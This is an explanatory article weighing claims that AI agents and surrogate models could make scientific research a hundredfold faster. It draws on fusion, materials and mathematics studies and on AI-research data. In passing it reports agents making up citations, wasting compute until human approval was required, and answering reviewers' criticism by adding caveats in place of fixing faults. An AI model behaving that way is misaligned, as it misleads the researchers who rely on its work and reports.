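The computing time needed to produce training data explains part of the difference between the two fields. Puech and colleagues solved about 200,000 power-flow cases for a small standard grid in under seven core-hours, or about a tenth of a second each. At that speed, a team can make all the training data it wants, but there is less time to save. Turbulence simulations take much longer, so there is far more room for a speed-up but there are far fewer examples. The largest speed-ups are therefore likely to come from fields where researchers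 have the least data for checking them.

### Where the predictions can fail

The National Academies say the reduction in computing could be as large as a factor of 100,000, citing models of the Earth system. But they also warn that foundation models may not yet match the accuracy of conventional solvers. The models have not been shown to handle new shapes and starting conditions reliably, or abrupt changes such as melting, shock waves and the failure of a material. This is a serious limitation for a programme meant to develop new reactors and materials, because the most interesting designs will often be the least like the training data.

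The grid has an unusually good safeguard against this. Software can put GENCO's predicted voltages back into the equations and check whether the power entering each junction matches the power leaving it. The developers recommend that operators screen most cases with GENCO, use this check to flag the suspect or critical ones, and send those to a conventional solver. They don't present GENCO as a replacement for the tools that run the grid in real time, and its performance on a completely unfamiliar grid remains an open problem.

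Turbulence has no check quite so simple. Yang and colleagues track whether a predicted state stays the same when the network decompresses it and compresses it again. A growing mismatch suggests that the prediction has drifted away from anything in the training data, but a small mismatch doesn't prove that the prediction is right. Comparing several copies of a network has a similar weakness, because copies trained on the same data can all make the same mistake. The National Academies concluded that foundation models have no real equivalent of the methods engineers use to validate conventional simulations and estimate their uncertainty. They advised DOE to combine foundation models with conventional simulations and keep investing in its solvers.

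A surrogate also reproduces the errors of the simulation it was trained on. If the simulation overstates heat loss by 20 per cent, a perfect surrogate will too. It will still pass every test on held-back runs, because those runs contain the same error, which only measurements can reveal. Gil told Larson that fusion codes closely match experimental results. That is reassuring for machines like the existing ones, but less so for a reactor that nobody has built.

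Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory dealt with this problem by training on experiments as well as simulations. Its National Ignition Facility fires the world's most energetic laser at a tiny capsule of hydrogen fuel. In December 2022, a shot released 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from about 2.1 megajoules of laser light, the first to produce more energy than the laser delivered. *Predicting fusion ignition at the National Ignition Facility with physics-informed deep learning* (Spears, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) describes how the laboratory forecast the result by combining simulations, deep learning and data from earlier shots.

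Their paper puts the probability of success at 74 per cent. The laboratory's director was more cautious in the week after the shot, saying the forecast had been "better than 50%", according to FedScoop's *Machine-learning models predicted ignition in fusion breakthrough experiment*. Imperial College London's *Predicting fusion ignition*, the abstract of a talk on the work, gives a figure of around 50 per cent. One successful shot can't settle which number was better. The same abstract offers more persuasive evidence for the model, reporting that the forecast was much higher than for any previous design. The model made this forecast with the help of real shots that had failed.

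### AlphaFold learned from measurements

Gil's usual example of what AI can do for science is AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the three-dimensional shape of proteins. He told Nuwer that scientists had worked out roughly 200,000 protein structures by experiment over 50 years, and AI had used them to expand the number to more than 200 million in a few years. The experimental structures came from the Protein Data Bank, which Brookhaven helped set up in 1971.

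AlphaFold's success is a poor guide to what surrogates will do. AlphaFold learned from measured structures, so errors in a simulation did not limit its accuracy. It also gave biologists answers they had no practical way to calculate, whereas a surrogate speeds up a calculation that physicists can already do. The thousandfold increase Gil cites compares the number of predicted structures with the number of measured ones. Many of the predictions are excellent, but a biologist who needs to be certain of one still has to check it in the laboratory.

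Larson reports that Gil would count the Genesis Mission a success if it produced 50 to 100 breakthroughs comparable to AlphaFold within three to five years. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, argues that building more models like AlphaFold mainly requires rich scientific datasets. Few fields have anything like the Protein Data Bank, and building another could easily take longer than five years. So most of Gil's breakthroughs would have to come from fields that already have good measurements, laboratories that can produce new measurements very quickly, or simulations that experiments have already shown to be reliable.

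## AI agents that carry out the steps of research

A surrogate model makes a calculation faster, but someone still has to decide what to calculate, set up the run and interpret the result. Gil wants AI agents to do much of this work. At AEI he spoke of agentic workflows "that take a complex scientific chain", but Broadband Breakfast ends the quotation before he says what the agents would do. The claim that they would carry out the whole scientific method is in the reporter's words. In slides for its advisers a month later, the DOE Office of Science described agentic workflows more modestly, as a way to "automate and streamline complex processes" such as planning experiments.

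### What makes a workflow agentic

An agent works in a loop. A language model reads the goal and a record of what has happened so far, then writes a request to use a tool, such as a simulation program. Ordinary software runs the tool and adds the output to the record. The model reads the updated record and picks the next step, and the loop repeats until the agent reaches the goal or someone stops it.

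Suppose a team is simulating a series of magnetic compounds. With a fixed automated pipeline, a programmer decides in advance that every compound gets the same simulation and plot, so the pipeline plots a strange result like any other. A chatbot might tell the scientist that the strange result comes from too coarse a grid, but the scientist has to rerun the simulation. An agent can rerun it with a finer grid and use the new result to choose the next compound.

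A robotic laboratory uses machines to prepare, move or measure physical samples. The machines can follow a fixed schedule without any language model, and an agentic workflow can run entirely on computers. DOE hopes to combine robots and agents in "self-driving" laboratories, where AI chooses the experiments and robots carry them out.

*Rethinking Scientific Discovery in the Agentic Era* (2026) finds that most agent systems for research are still organised as pipelines or scripts, and that they generally lack robust ways to recover from failures or to track where a result came from. Developers disagree about how much to leave to the agent. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, contrasts the AI Scientist, a 2024 system that develops its own idea into a written paper, with Agent Laboratory, which its developers designed to assist human researchers. Agent Laboratory starts from a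 person's idea, reviews the literature, runs experiments and writes a report, and the person can give feedback along the way.

### A fusion study at Livermore

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory has tried agents on a problem in laser fusion. When a laser squeezes a fuel capsule, small ripples where a heavy material pushes into a lighter one can grow into mushroom-shaped plumes. The materials mix, and the fuel may fail to ignite. In *Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Design Exploration on High Performance Computing*, Menon, Jekel and colleagues (2026) used a system called MADA to search for conditions that keep the mixing low.

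The mixing score is the average of 4α(1 − α) over every point in the simulation, where α is the share of heavy fluid at that point. It is 0 if the fluids stay apart and 1 if they mix completely. The simulation had ten settings, of which eight could vary continuously and two were whole numbers that determined the pattern of the first ripples. MADA divides the work among agents, mainly one that manages computing jobs and one that analyses results and proposes new designs. Both ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

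| Step | What the agents do | What a person does | How the result is checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Turn the description into a plan | Describes the problem, the settings and the goal in ordinary language | The person can read and correct the plan |
| First design | Choose 200 combinations spread across all ten settings | Sets the allowed ranges | Software rejects incorrect values and sends back an error |
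| Simulation | Write the input files, submit the jobs and watch them | Nothing, unless something goes wrong | The supercomputer's scheduler reports which jobs failed |
| Analysis | Rank the designs | Can look at the rankings and plots | A fixed program, not the language model, calculates the score |
| New hypothesis | Propose four follow-up studies, with reasons | Approves each study before it starts | The person judges the reasons |
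| Follow-up | Run about 1,600 more simulations in waves and rank them | Decides whether to continue | The new scores support the hypothesis or don't |

The first 200 simulations produced two good designs with different ripple patterns, scoring 0.0244 and 0.0272 (lower is better). The agents proposed the obvious next step, searching around each design. They also proposed swapping the patterns, so that settings close to one design ran with the ripples of the other. One of these swaps produced the campaign's best score, 0.0179, in only 60 simulations. The largest follow-up study ran 1,000 simulations, and its best score was 0.0202.

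The swap was a good idea, but a careful physicist might well have had it too, and the team reports no conventional search on the same problem for comparison. MADA more clearly saved labour. In a smaller study, it ran 40 simulations in about 40 minutes, with each still taking its usual 20 minutes. Menon and colleagues say this job typically takes an expert days because of all the scripts to write and output to read.

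In early trials, fully autonomous agents wasted computer time on badly conceived runs, so the team required human approval before expensive decisions.

MADA covers only the middle of Gil's scientific chain. It does no literature search, a person supplies the question, and the paper reports no physical experiment to test the winning design. Other agents do search the literature, but this carries risks. OpenAI warned that GPT-5, now an old model, sometimes made up plausible citations. Existing agent systems also largely start work after someone has chosen a dataset and obtained access to it, according to *Multi-Agent Discovery and Resource-Aware Autonomous Exploration of Scientific Datasets* (2026).

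### How errors accumulate

Each step in a long chain must be very reliable for the whole chain to succeed. If each of ten steps succeeds 95 per cent of the time, and failures are independent, the chance that all ten succeed is about 60 per cent. At 99 per cent per step, it is about 90 per cent.

Checks between steps can improve this a great deal. Suppose a step has a chance p of being right, a check catches a share c of the errors, and the agent repeats the step until it passes. If the check never rejects good work, the chance that the step ends up right is p ÷ (p + (1 − p)(1 − c)). For ten steps, each with p at 95 per cent, the formula gives the following results.

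| Share of errors the check catches | Runs with all ten steps right | Runs that finish with a hidden error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 40% |
| Half | 77% | 23% |
| 90% | 95% | 5% |
| 99% | 99.5% | 0.5% |

Steps that succeed 95 per cent of the time and have a good check are more reliable than steps that succeed 99 per cent of the time without one. Repeating the failed steps adds only about 5 per cent to the work, which is trivial for a short calculation.

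Dawson, Beal and colleagues (2026), in *LARA-HPC*, built checks like these into an agent system for simulating molecules and materials. Before a job goes to the supercomputer, software checks for coding mistakes and impossible physical settings. The simulation program then does a "dry run", reading the inputs and working out what resources it would need without doing the calculation. Dawson and colleagues consider even a 95 per cent success rate too low for supercomputers, because a bad job can waste a lot of computing time and queues make trial and error slow.

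Another option is to redesign the chain. In *On Jaggedness*, Coey expects people to build new sequences of tasks in which AI is very reliable at every step. Livermore did this on a small scale by giving its agents narrow tools, such as one that submits jobs and one that calculates a score. These tools also make it harder for an agent to stray outside its task.

The table understates the problem of errors that look like good results. To find how much energy holds a molecule together, a chemist calculates the energy of the molecule and of its separate atoms, then subtracts one from the other. If an agent uses one approximation for the molecule and another for the atoms, both calculations can finish without a warning, and the difference will look reasonable but mean nothing. Repeating the step probably won't help, because the agent may well make the same choice again.

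A mild example comes from a test of MADA in which the agents used a surrogate model to look for the shape of a copper surface that would create the strongest jet when a shock wave hit it. The runs tended to settle on the same shape, with bumps of alternating sign, although a better one was available. The agents' log gave a sensible and accurate explanation for the shape and correctly noted that small changes to it never improved the score. When the task was to find the weakest jet, the agents reached the best answer in all five runs, while many of 100 runs of a conventional optimiser got stuck.

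An undetected error can also spread to later work. In October 2026, OpenAI withdrew three mathematical manuscripts the day after releasing them, because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). OpenAI revised 14 others the same day. Mathematicians can find such a mistake by reading the proof, but in an experimental field it might take months of laboratory work to discover that an early result was wrong.

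### Was this science fiction in 2021?

Gil's "five years ago" means early 2021, nearly two years before ChatGPT. Automation was already routine then. Menon and colleagues list several programs that had long been running chains of simulations, provided a person spelled out every step. With the new agents, a scientist can state a goal in ordinary English and leave the system to work out the steps. By 2023, Daniil Boiko and colleagues had already built a system in which language models controlled physical experiments through robotic equipment. Gil's remark fairly describes how remote this seemed in 2021, although "science fiction" understates the role of the older automation on which the agents rely.

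DOE also had working examples before the talk. According to Zhang, Gil told Congress in December 2025 that the department had built some workflows in which supercomputers conduct experiments autonomously and iterate on the results. *A Cloud-based Multi-Agentic Workflow for Science* (2026), from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, came out the month before the talk.

Some systems now carry out long chains of steps reliably. At BESIII, a particle physics experiment in Beijing, a group of agents called Dr. Sai carries out full analyses from a question in ordinary language. The review *Machine Learning Meets High-Energy Nuclear Physics* (2026) reports a success rate of over 90 per cent for Dr. Sai. In a ten-step analysis, each step would have to succeed about 99 per cent of the time to reach that figure. Particle physics suits agents unusually well because the analysis starts from data the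 detector has already recorded and follows methods that physicists have standardised over decades.

### How often agents succeed

Some of the most detailed figures come from AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, estimates how often agents complete tasks for the company's researchers without human help, grouping the tasks by how long they would take a person. From March to October, the estimated success rate on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23 to 46 per cent. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

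Agents' success rates varied widely by type of work. From August to mid-October, they succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25 per cent of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

These rates come from real work rather than a fixed test, which makes them more relevant but harder to interpret. OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed what they assigned to agents, so part of the improvement could come from people learning which tasks to hand over.

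At 46 per cent, an agent would complete three such tasks in a row only about one time in ten. Kirgis (2026), in *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb*, calls a 50 per cent success rate on a six-hour task "essentially useless" because an agent is unlikely to complete several such tasks in a row. That judgement is too harsh when a person can quickly spot a failure and try again. OpenAI's researchers find the agents useful. The median researcher used $2,400 worth a day at list prices, and in a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40 per cent of their team's headcount to keep frontier agents for three months. In interviews, though, researchers criticised the agents' judgement and complained of "AI slop".

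An agent's success can also depend on human help. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that, in an earlier OpenAI study from January to July, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Automatic scoring can also overstate an agent's success. METR (2025), an independent evaluator of AI systems, tried early-2025 agents on 18 real programming tasks and found that they often wrote code that worked but was hard to use without changes.

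Agents have more trouble when the task is vague. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from AI as Normal Technology, describes a study in which a team from Princeton, the UK's AI Security Institute and elsewhere gave frontier agents the main questions of two unpublished AI papers. The agents had six days, thousands of dollars of credit for AI models, and computing power. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both.

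The researchers spent over a hundred hours reading the logs. The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but quickly dropped them after trying them on poor or synthetic data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and finished with more than half of their credit unspent. An AI reviewer found many of the faults that the human experts later raised, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

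Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. The project's leaders acknowledge that they are well-known sceptics of rapid AI progress. Still, the failures of judgement in the logs are specific, and they are consistent with complaints from OpenAI's own researchers.

Comparable numbers for laboratory science are harder to find. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who writes a newsletter on AI research, describes SciResearch-Eval, a 2026 test of scientific judgement in agents that run experiments. Equipment in the test can break without warning, so an agent has to allow for false readings. Clark reports that only a couple of the most powerful models could handle this. Trusting false readings is a serious weakness in laboratory work, because a broken sensor often keeps producing numbers.

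The Genesis Mission may eventually supply better evidence. According to the DOE Office of Science, each Phase I team must demonstrate a research workflow that uses AI and assess quantitatively whether it is on course for a transformative result. DOE then decides, normally after six months, whether the team can advance to a larger award.

### What computers can check, and what needs an experiment

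Agents have an advantage where a computer can confirm an answer, but easy checking is evidently not enough by itself. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) found that the pace of discovery in mathematics and in software vulnerabilities had clearly changed by August, and the wave of AI proofs has grown since. It found no clear change in seven measures of algorithmic efficiency, including records for data compression and the strength of a chess program, though a computer can check those too.

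Scientific software is a harder case. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes a field report by OpenAI and academic partners in which coding agents updated and sped up old research programs, but much of the work moved from writing code to verifying the results. A program can run faster and pass its tests but still give the wrong answer in a case nobody tested. Simulations run by agents, like those used to train surrogates, still need to be confirmed by measurements.

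Robotic laboratories could supply those measurements. A robot can work through the night, repeat a procedure the same way each time and record every setting, which would also spare scientists much of the work of making the data AI-ready. DOE has made autonomous laboratories one of its 26 challenges. In December 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright visited Pacific Northwest National Laboratory to announce a new platform for experiments on microbes that live without oxygen. Zhang quotes a description of the platform as "autonomous-capable", which doesn't specify how much of the time it will run without people.

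Robots in such laboratories are good at the movements their designers planned for, but the work stalls over the many small jobs that require other movements. At Oak Ridge, for example, technicians still had to water the ailing pennycress themselves.

The larger obstacle is time. Checking and repeating a step works well at Livermore, where a simulation of the fluids takes 10 to 15 minutes, but repeating a failed plant experiment takes another 40 days. A laboratory can get more results per run by growing many plants side by side. An agent still has to wait just as long to learn from one experiment and design the next.

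The Department of Energy's October awards include projects at both ends of this range. MAESTRO, led by the University of California, Irvine, will use several agents to map and manage deep underground reservoirs for geothermal energy. The best way to test such a map is to drill a well, which is slow and expensive. MOAT-Core, led by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, aims to run and design particle accelerators autonomously. Agents will probably make faster progress on accelerators, since operators already control the machines by computer and can often see the effect of a change within seconds. A bad setting can still waste scarce beam time.

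## What a hundredfold acceleration would mean

Surrogate models already make some calculations thousands of times faster, so if Gil meant only that one step of research can go a hundred times faster, that had already happened when he spoke. Broadband Breakfast's sentence suggests a much larger claim, because it applies the hundredfold acceleration to "scientific research" without naming a particular part. Gil could have meant at least four things.

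| Reading | What becomes a hundred times greater | What it would look like |
|---|---|---|
| Step speed-up | The speed of one step, such as a simulation | A calculation that took 100 hours takes one |
| Whole-project speed-up | The speed from question to established result | A five-year project takes 18 days |
| Number of results | The findings that the same scientists produce in a year | A laboratory that published 50 papers a year publishes 5,000 |
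| Value of science | The benefit people get from a year of research | Each year brings a century's worth of progress at the old rate |

The results of a single experiment can differ greatly across these measures. In the pennycress run at Oak Ridge, analysis was 600 times faster, but this shortened an experiment of more than 40 days by only about 12 hours, or little more than 1 per cent. The experiment also yielded about a hundred times as many plant traits, though it is too early to say how useful the extra ones are.

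Taken literally, the reporter's sentence describes faster research in general, which is closest to a whole-project speed-up. It doesn't mention the number or value of results, so there is no good reason to attribute a claim about either to Gil. His other 2026 appearances suggest a more modest claim. The only hundredfold figure found in them is for Brookhaven's Grid FM, in the Power Magazine podcast interview, and it refers to a step speed-up. When Gil talks about research as a whole, he talks about a doubling. He may well have used an example like Grid FM at AEI, and a reporter with little space could easily have turned it into a statement about all of science. That is a guess, but it fits the rest of what he said that year.

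The Department of Energy's website makes a large claim about whole projects, promising to "accelerate discovery from years to months". Going from five years to five months would be a twelvefold speed-up, which is extraordinary but only about an eighth of a hundredfold. IBM's *The scientific sprint* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic and one of the more optimistic forecasters, as expecting AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10, roughly a tenfold acceleration. The director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) was more guarded, acknowledging in NIH's *Statement on the Launch of the Bio Genesis Mission*, which announced the agency's part of the programme, that promises of faster discovery through AI are not new and that scepticism is warranted.

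### How a hundredfold and a doubling can both be true

A hundredfold increase in ten years would require growth of about 58 per cent a year, compared with 7 per cent for a doubling. At the pace of the doubling goal, American science would need 66 years to become a hundred times as productive, so the two figures can't both describe its productivity over the next decade.

They can both be true if the hundredfold describes a step and the doubling describes the whole. In 1967 Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, pointed out that adding processors to a computer speeds up only the part of a program that the processors can share. The same reasoning, now known as Amdahl's law, applies to a research project whose steps follow one another:

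S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here S is the whole-project speed-up, p is the share of the project's original time that AI accelerates (from 0 to 1), and s is the step speed-up for that share. The term 1 − p is the time AI does not accelerate, and p/s is the time the accelerated work now takes.

| Share of the project's time that AI accelerates | Whole-project speed-up if that share goes 100 times faster | Limit if that share takes no time at all |
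|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 4.8 | 5 |
| 90% | 9.2 | 10 |
| 95% | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 50.3 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 91.0 | 1,000 |

To double a project's speed, AI has to make just over half of the work a hundred times faster. If it did so across American science, DOE would roughly meet its goal even if the rest of the research went no faster than before. Speeding up a whole project a hundredfold is far harder, because even if AI did its share of the work instantly, that share would have to account for 99 per cent of the original time.

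If computation takes up half of a project's time, accelerating it more than a hundredfold also gains almost nothing. Even an infinitely fast computer would only raise the speed-up of the whole project from 1.98 to 2, so the laboratory would do better to spend its money on speeding up the other half.

The table uses invented times to show how a five-year materials project might spend its months. In the middle column, AI makes the reading, simulation and analysis a hundred times faster. In the last column, robots also make samples five times faster, and the laboratory halves the time for measurement and publication.

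| Step | Months now | With AI on the computer work | With faster laboratory work as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading and planning | 6 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Simulation | 18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Making samples | 12 | 12 | 2.4 |
| Waiting for beam time and measuring | 12 | 12 | 6 |
| Analysis | 6 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Writing and peer review | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Total | 60 | 30.3 | 11.7 |
| Whole-project speed-up | | 2.0 | 5.1 |

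A fivefold acceleration would be a major achievement for any laboratory. A hundredfold acceleration would mean finishing everything in 18 days, but writing and peer review alone take about three months in the last column.

### The argument for a hundredfold

Broadband Breakfast's article gives no argument for the hundredfold claim. Someone who believed that the claim applied to whole projects and their value could argue roughly as follows.

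1. AI will do the reading, calculation, coding and analysis in a project at least a hundred times faster than people do.
2. Robots, better predictions and redesigned projects will shrink the remaining steps by a similar factor.
3. Good ideas won't run out, so faster projects will keep producing results worth having.

The claim about computer work is plausible where software can check the answer. Agents still fail often enough on long tasks that people have to supervise them, but their reliability is improving quickly. Speeding up the rest of the project is much harder.

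Some experiments are slow because the process they study is slow. Engineers who want to know how a reactor steel stretches under years of heat and load must either keep it hot and loaded for a long time or extrapolate. Running many experiments side by side, the usual reply, may not produce any one answer much sooner.

Suppose a team wants to find the temperature at which a coating fails, to within a thousandth of the range it is considering, and each test takes a month. If the team tests one sample at a time, it can halve the range each month and finish in ten months. With nine samples at once, it can narrow the range tenfold each month and finish in three. With 99, it needs two. So running 99 times as many tests in parallel makes this project only five times faster.

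A better reply is that AI can predict which experiments will fail, so the team can skip most of them. If chemists usually have to make 20 compounds, one after another, to find one that works, a model that always picked the right compound first would make the search 20 times faster. But a hundredfold gain would require a search that normally takes a hundred attempts and a model that is almost never wrong. Such models tend to be least reliable on unfamiliar designs, where these searches are longest.

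Construction is harder to avoid. In Axios' *What's next for the Genesis Mission* (2026), published two weeks after the AEI talk, Gil gave ambitious target dates of 2028 for quantum computers that aren't error-prone and the 2030s for commercially viable fusion plants. But if whole projects were about to go a hundred times faster, a decade of fusion development would take about five weeks. Gil was evidently still allowing time for people to pour concrete and wind magnets.

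Approval may be easier to speed up than it seems. According to Power Magazine, grid operators find that 80 to 90 per cent of developers' applications to connect to the grid are deficient. DOE's Office of Electricity is developing a system of AI agents to help applicants find and correct errors before they submit, which could let connection studies begin up to a year sooner. That is far more time than most projects could save by speeding up a calculation, although the studies would still have to be done and the lines built.

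Peer review is only a partial obstacle to a hundredfold acceleration, because many scientists post papers online before a journal accepts them, and others can build on the results without waiting. But AI could make the bottleneck worse by producing more papers than anyone can read.

The most persuasive reply is that Amdahl's law assumes a fixed list of steps. John Gustafson, a computer scientist, similarly observed in 1988 that people with faster computers tend to take on bigger problems rather than finish the old ones sooner. Scientists can also drop a step. A biologist who needs only the rough shape of a protein can now use AlphaFold's prediction and skip months of laboratory work, which could be a hundredfold speed-up for that project. Similar speed-ups will follow, but only where a prediction is good enough to replace the experiment.

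The supply of ideas could also limit acceleration. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that keeping up the historical doubling of computer-chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. It also estimated that research productivity across the US economy halves about every 13 years. AI may find ideas that people would have missed, or connect fields that no one person could master. But faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so the same amount of AI would speed up research less and less.

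### AI research is going about twice as fast

Some of the best evidence on the acceleration of a whole line of research comes from AI research itself. From August to October 2026 METR, which evaluates AI systems, examined internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) gives the measured ratio as 1.9, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI.

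The number depends on the method. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but the redactions covered its analysis of bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) points out. That analysis would have been especially useful for judging other sciences.

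Some of Anthropic's staff guessed in informal polls that AI was making them up to 12 times faster. METR gave these answers little weight. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier company survey for its sample size and how it framed its questions. But the staff could be right about their own work even if the whole company is going only twice as fast.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains how. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment. AI models get better through larger training runs and through better algorithms. If only the algorithms are improving faster, they have to improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra uses a simple economic model in which the two matter equally:

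R = √(L × K)

R is the rate at which researchers find improvements, L is the amount of research labour, including AI's, and K is the computing power for experiments. If K stays the same, doubling R takes four times as much labour and tripling it takes nine times as much. Cotra then accounts for easy ideas running out faster and estimates a labour speed-up of very roughly tenfold, with a lot of uncertainty.

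By the same formula, a laboratory with a fixed number of X-ray beams would need 10,000 times as much research labour to go a hundred times faster. To go twice as fast, it would need four times as much, which agents could conceivably supply. Even these estimates may be too optimistic, because the formula assumes that enough labour can make up for almost any shortage of experiments. Under Amdahl's law, the shortage would limit the speedup no matter how much labour was added.

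Anthropic's programmers are a test of which picture is closer. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that lines of code per engineer per day had risen eightfold by the second quarter of 2026, but warns that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Thomas Kwa of METR thinks the real speed-up of Anthropic's researchers is plausibly more than twofold, though some colleagues disagree. One reader discussing his argument considered an engineer who used to spend half the day on work other than coding. If every line of code strictly required that other work, even instant coding could only have doubled the engineer's output. An eightfold rise therefore suggests that the other work also got faster, that engineers did less of it for each line, or that many of the extra lines were not worth much.

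AI research is unusually well suited to acceleration, since its experiments run on computers and its researchers get the newest models first. If even Anthropic is only about twice as fast, whole projects in fusion or materials are very unlikely to become a hundred times faster in the next few years. A doubling looks achievable, at least in fields that are mostly computation. But METR's figure is the rate at which benchmark scores improve, which has no direct equivalent in physics.

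### Mathematics comes closest to a hundredfold

In mathematics, the number of results has risen by roughly the factor in the news report. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the six months to early December. That is more than in all of 1992 to 2025, and the earlier record for one year was four. The recent pace is therefore 16 times that of the best previous year and at least 70 times the average. One of the problems was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and the company's AI, Claude, proved in November.

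At this rate, the other 68 problems would be solved in just over a year. The hardest will probably take longer, and mathematicians will presumably pose new ones, so a six-month count is a poor guide to the pace in ten years. Easy counterexamples made up only about a fifth of AI results among the top 300 problems, slightly less than their share of human results over the previous decade.

Many of the results were also cheap to produce. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. Its model had fully solved 63 per cent of the problems and proved special cases of another 27 per cent. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) estimate in *On mass-produced math* that each result took about three hours of computing on average and cost perhaps $100 to $1,000. A mathematician could easily spend years on one such problem. The model had tried about 4,000 problems, so it produced a result for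 roughly one in eleven.

The value of all this is much harder to establish. In one of the October papers, the model worked on the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. It excluded zeros from a quarter of the strip where they might have been. Leech and colleagues judged the result to be of unprecedented significance but no practical use. Six weeks later, the Riemann hypothesis was proved, which put all the zeros in that strip on a single line. The proof made the earlier theorem redundant, though a count of results would include both. The theorem's methods may still be useful.

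In *The Mathocalypse*, computer scientist Aaronson (2026) wrote that he knew of no direct practical implications of any of OpenAI's results. He thought this was a poor reason to belittle them, and had no doubt that mathematicians who understood the new ideas in all 372 papers could put some of them to practical use. Understanding that many papers takes people a long time, so it may become the next bottleneck unless they leave that to AI too.

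A proof needs no sample and no building, and a computer can check it, so p in Amdahl's law is close to 1. The results are therefore strong evidence that AI can multiply the output of a field made up almost entirely of reasoning, but weak evidence about a fusion experiment, where reasoning may take up less than half of the time.

### What AI has done for working scientists

The physical sciences have no count as dramatic as the one in mathematics, but Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied scientists' careers in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*. They used a language model to identify research that relied on AI among 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, received nearly five times as many citations, and became project leaders more than a year earlier.

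These are differences between two groups of people, and ambitious scientists with good funding were probably quicker to take up AI, so its true effect on output could well be smaller than threefold. Citations also would not rise fivefold if everyone used AI, because scientists would be competing for attention with colleagues who had the same tools. However, most of the papers came out before agents could carry out research, so the study provides little evidence about what agents will do.

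Hao and colleagues also found that adopting AI reduced the range of topics under study by nearly 5 per cent and scientists' engagement with one another's work by 22 per cent. A likely reason is that AI works best in fields with plenty of data, so scientists who use it gather in those fields. The effect on topics is small, but it matters because a hundred times as many papers would be much less than a hundred times as valuable if most of them examined the same few questions.

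### How DOE could measure a doubling

Gil has been fairly clear about the input side of the productivity ratio. In March he told Axios that the goal was to double the productivity and impact of spending on research and development, and in June, according to Nextgov, he spoke of America's "trillion dollar-a-year R&D engine". Companies spend most of that trillion, so DOE has set a target for much research that it neither funds nor directs.

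The output lacks a definition. Papers and patents are easy to count, but AI makes them easier to produce, as it does lines of code. Experts can grade results by importance. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, for example, describes open problems that the research group sorted into tiers with the help of mathematicians. This is a much better measure than a raw count, but grading all of American science this way would take an enormous amount of work. Economists such as Bloom and colleagues measure economic growth per researcher, which comes closer to value but can take decades to show up.

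The choice of measure also affects how hard the goal is. If research productivity kept halving every 13 years without AI, it would fall by about 40 per cent in a decade. Doubling today's productivity in that time would therefore require AI to make research about 3.4 times as productive as it would otherwise have been.

DOE could get a more useful answer by timing projects. It would give the platform to a random subset of comparable teams and record how long each team took to reach a result that others could confirm. Such trials are becoming harder to run. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) covers its experiments on software developers, many of whom no longer want to work without AI, which leaves an unrepresentative comparison group. But DOE can withhold its platform more easily than a chatbot, and it has already turned applicants away, so it could compare the teams that narrowly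 won Phase I awards with those that narrowly missed.

Gil's letter gave no starting level for the doubling, and DOE does not appear to have published one since. When Gil discussed measurable outcomes in June, he emphasised building advanced AI models tailored to science. DOE could cite those models as an achievement, but they aren't a ratio that can double. Without a starting figure, a future administration could declare success in 2035 by citing any measure that had doubled by then, and at least one almost certainly will have because AI is writing papers.

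## Companies, universities and who pays

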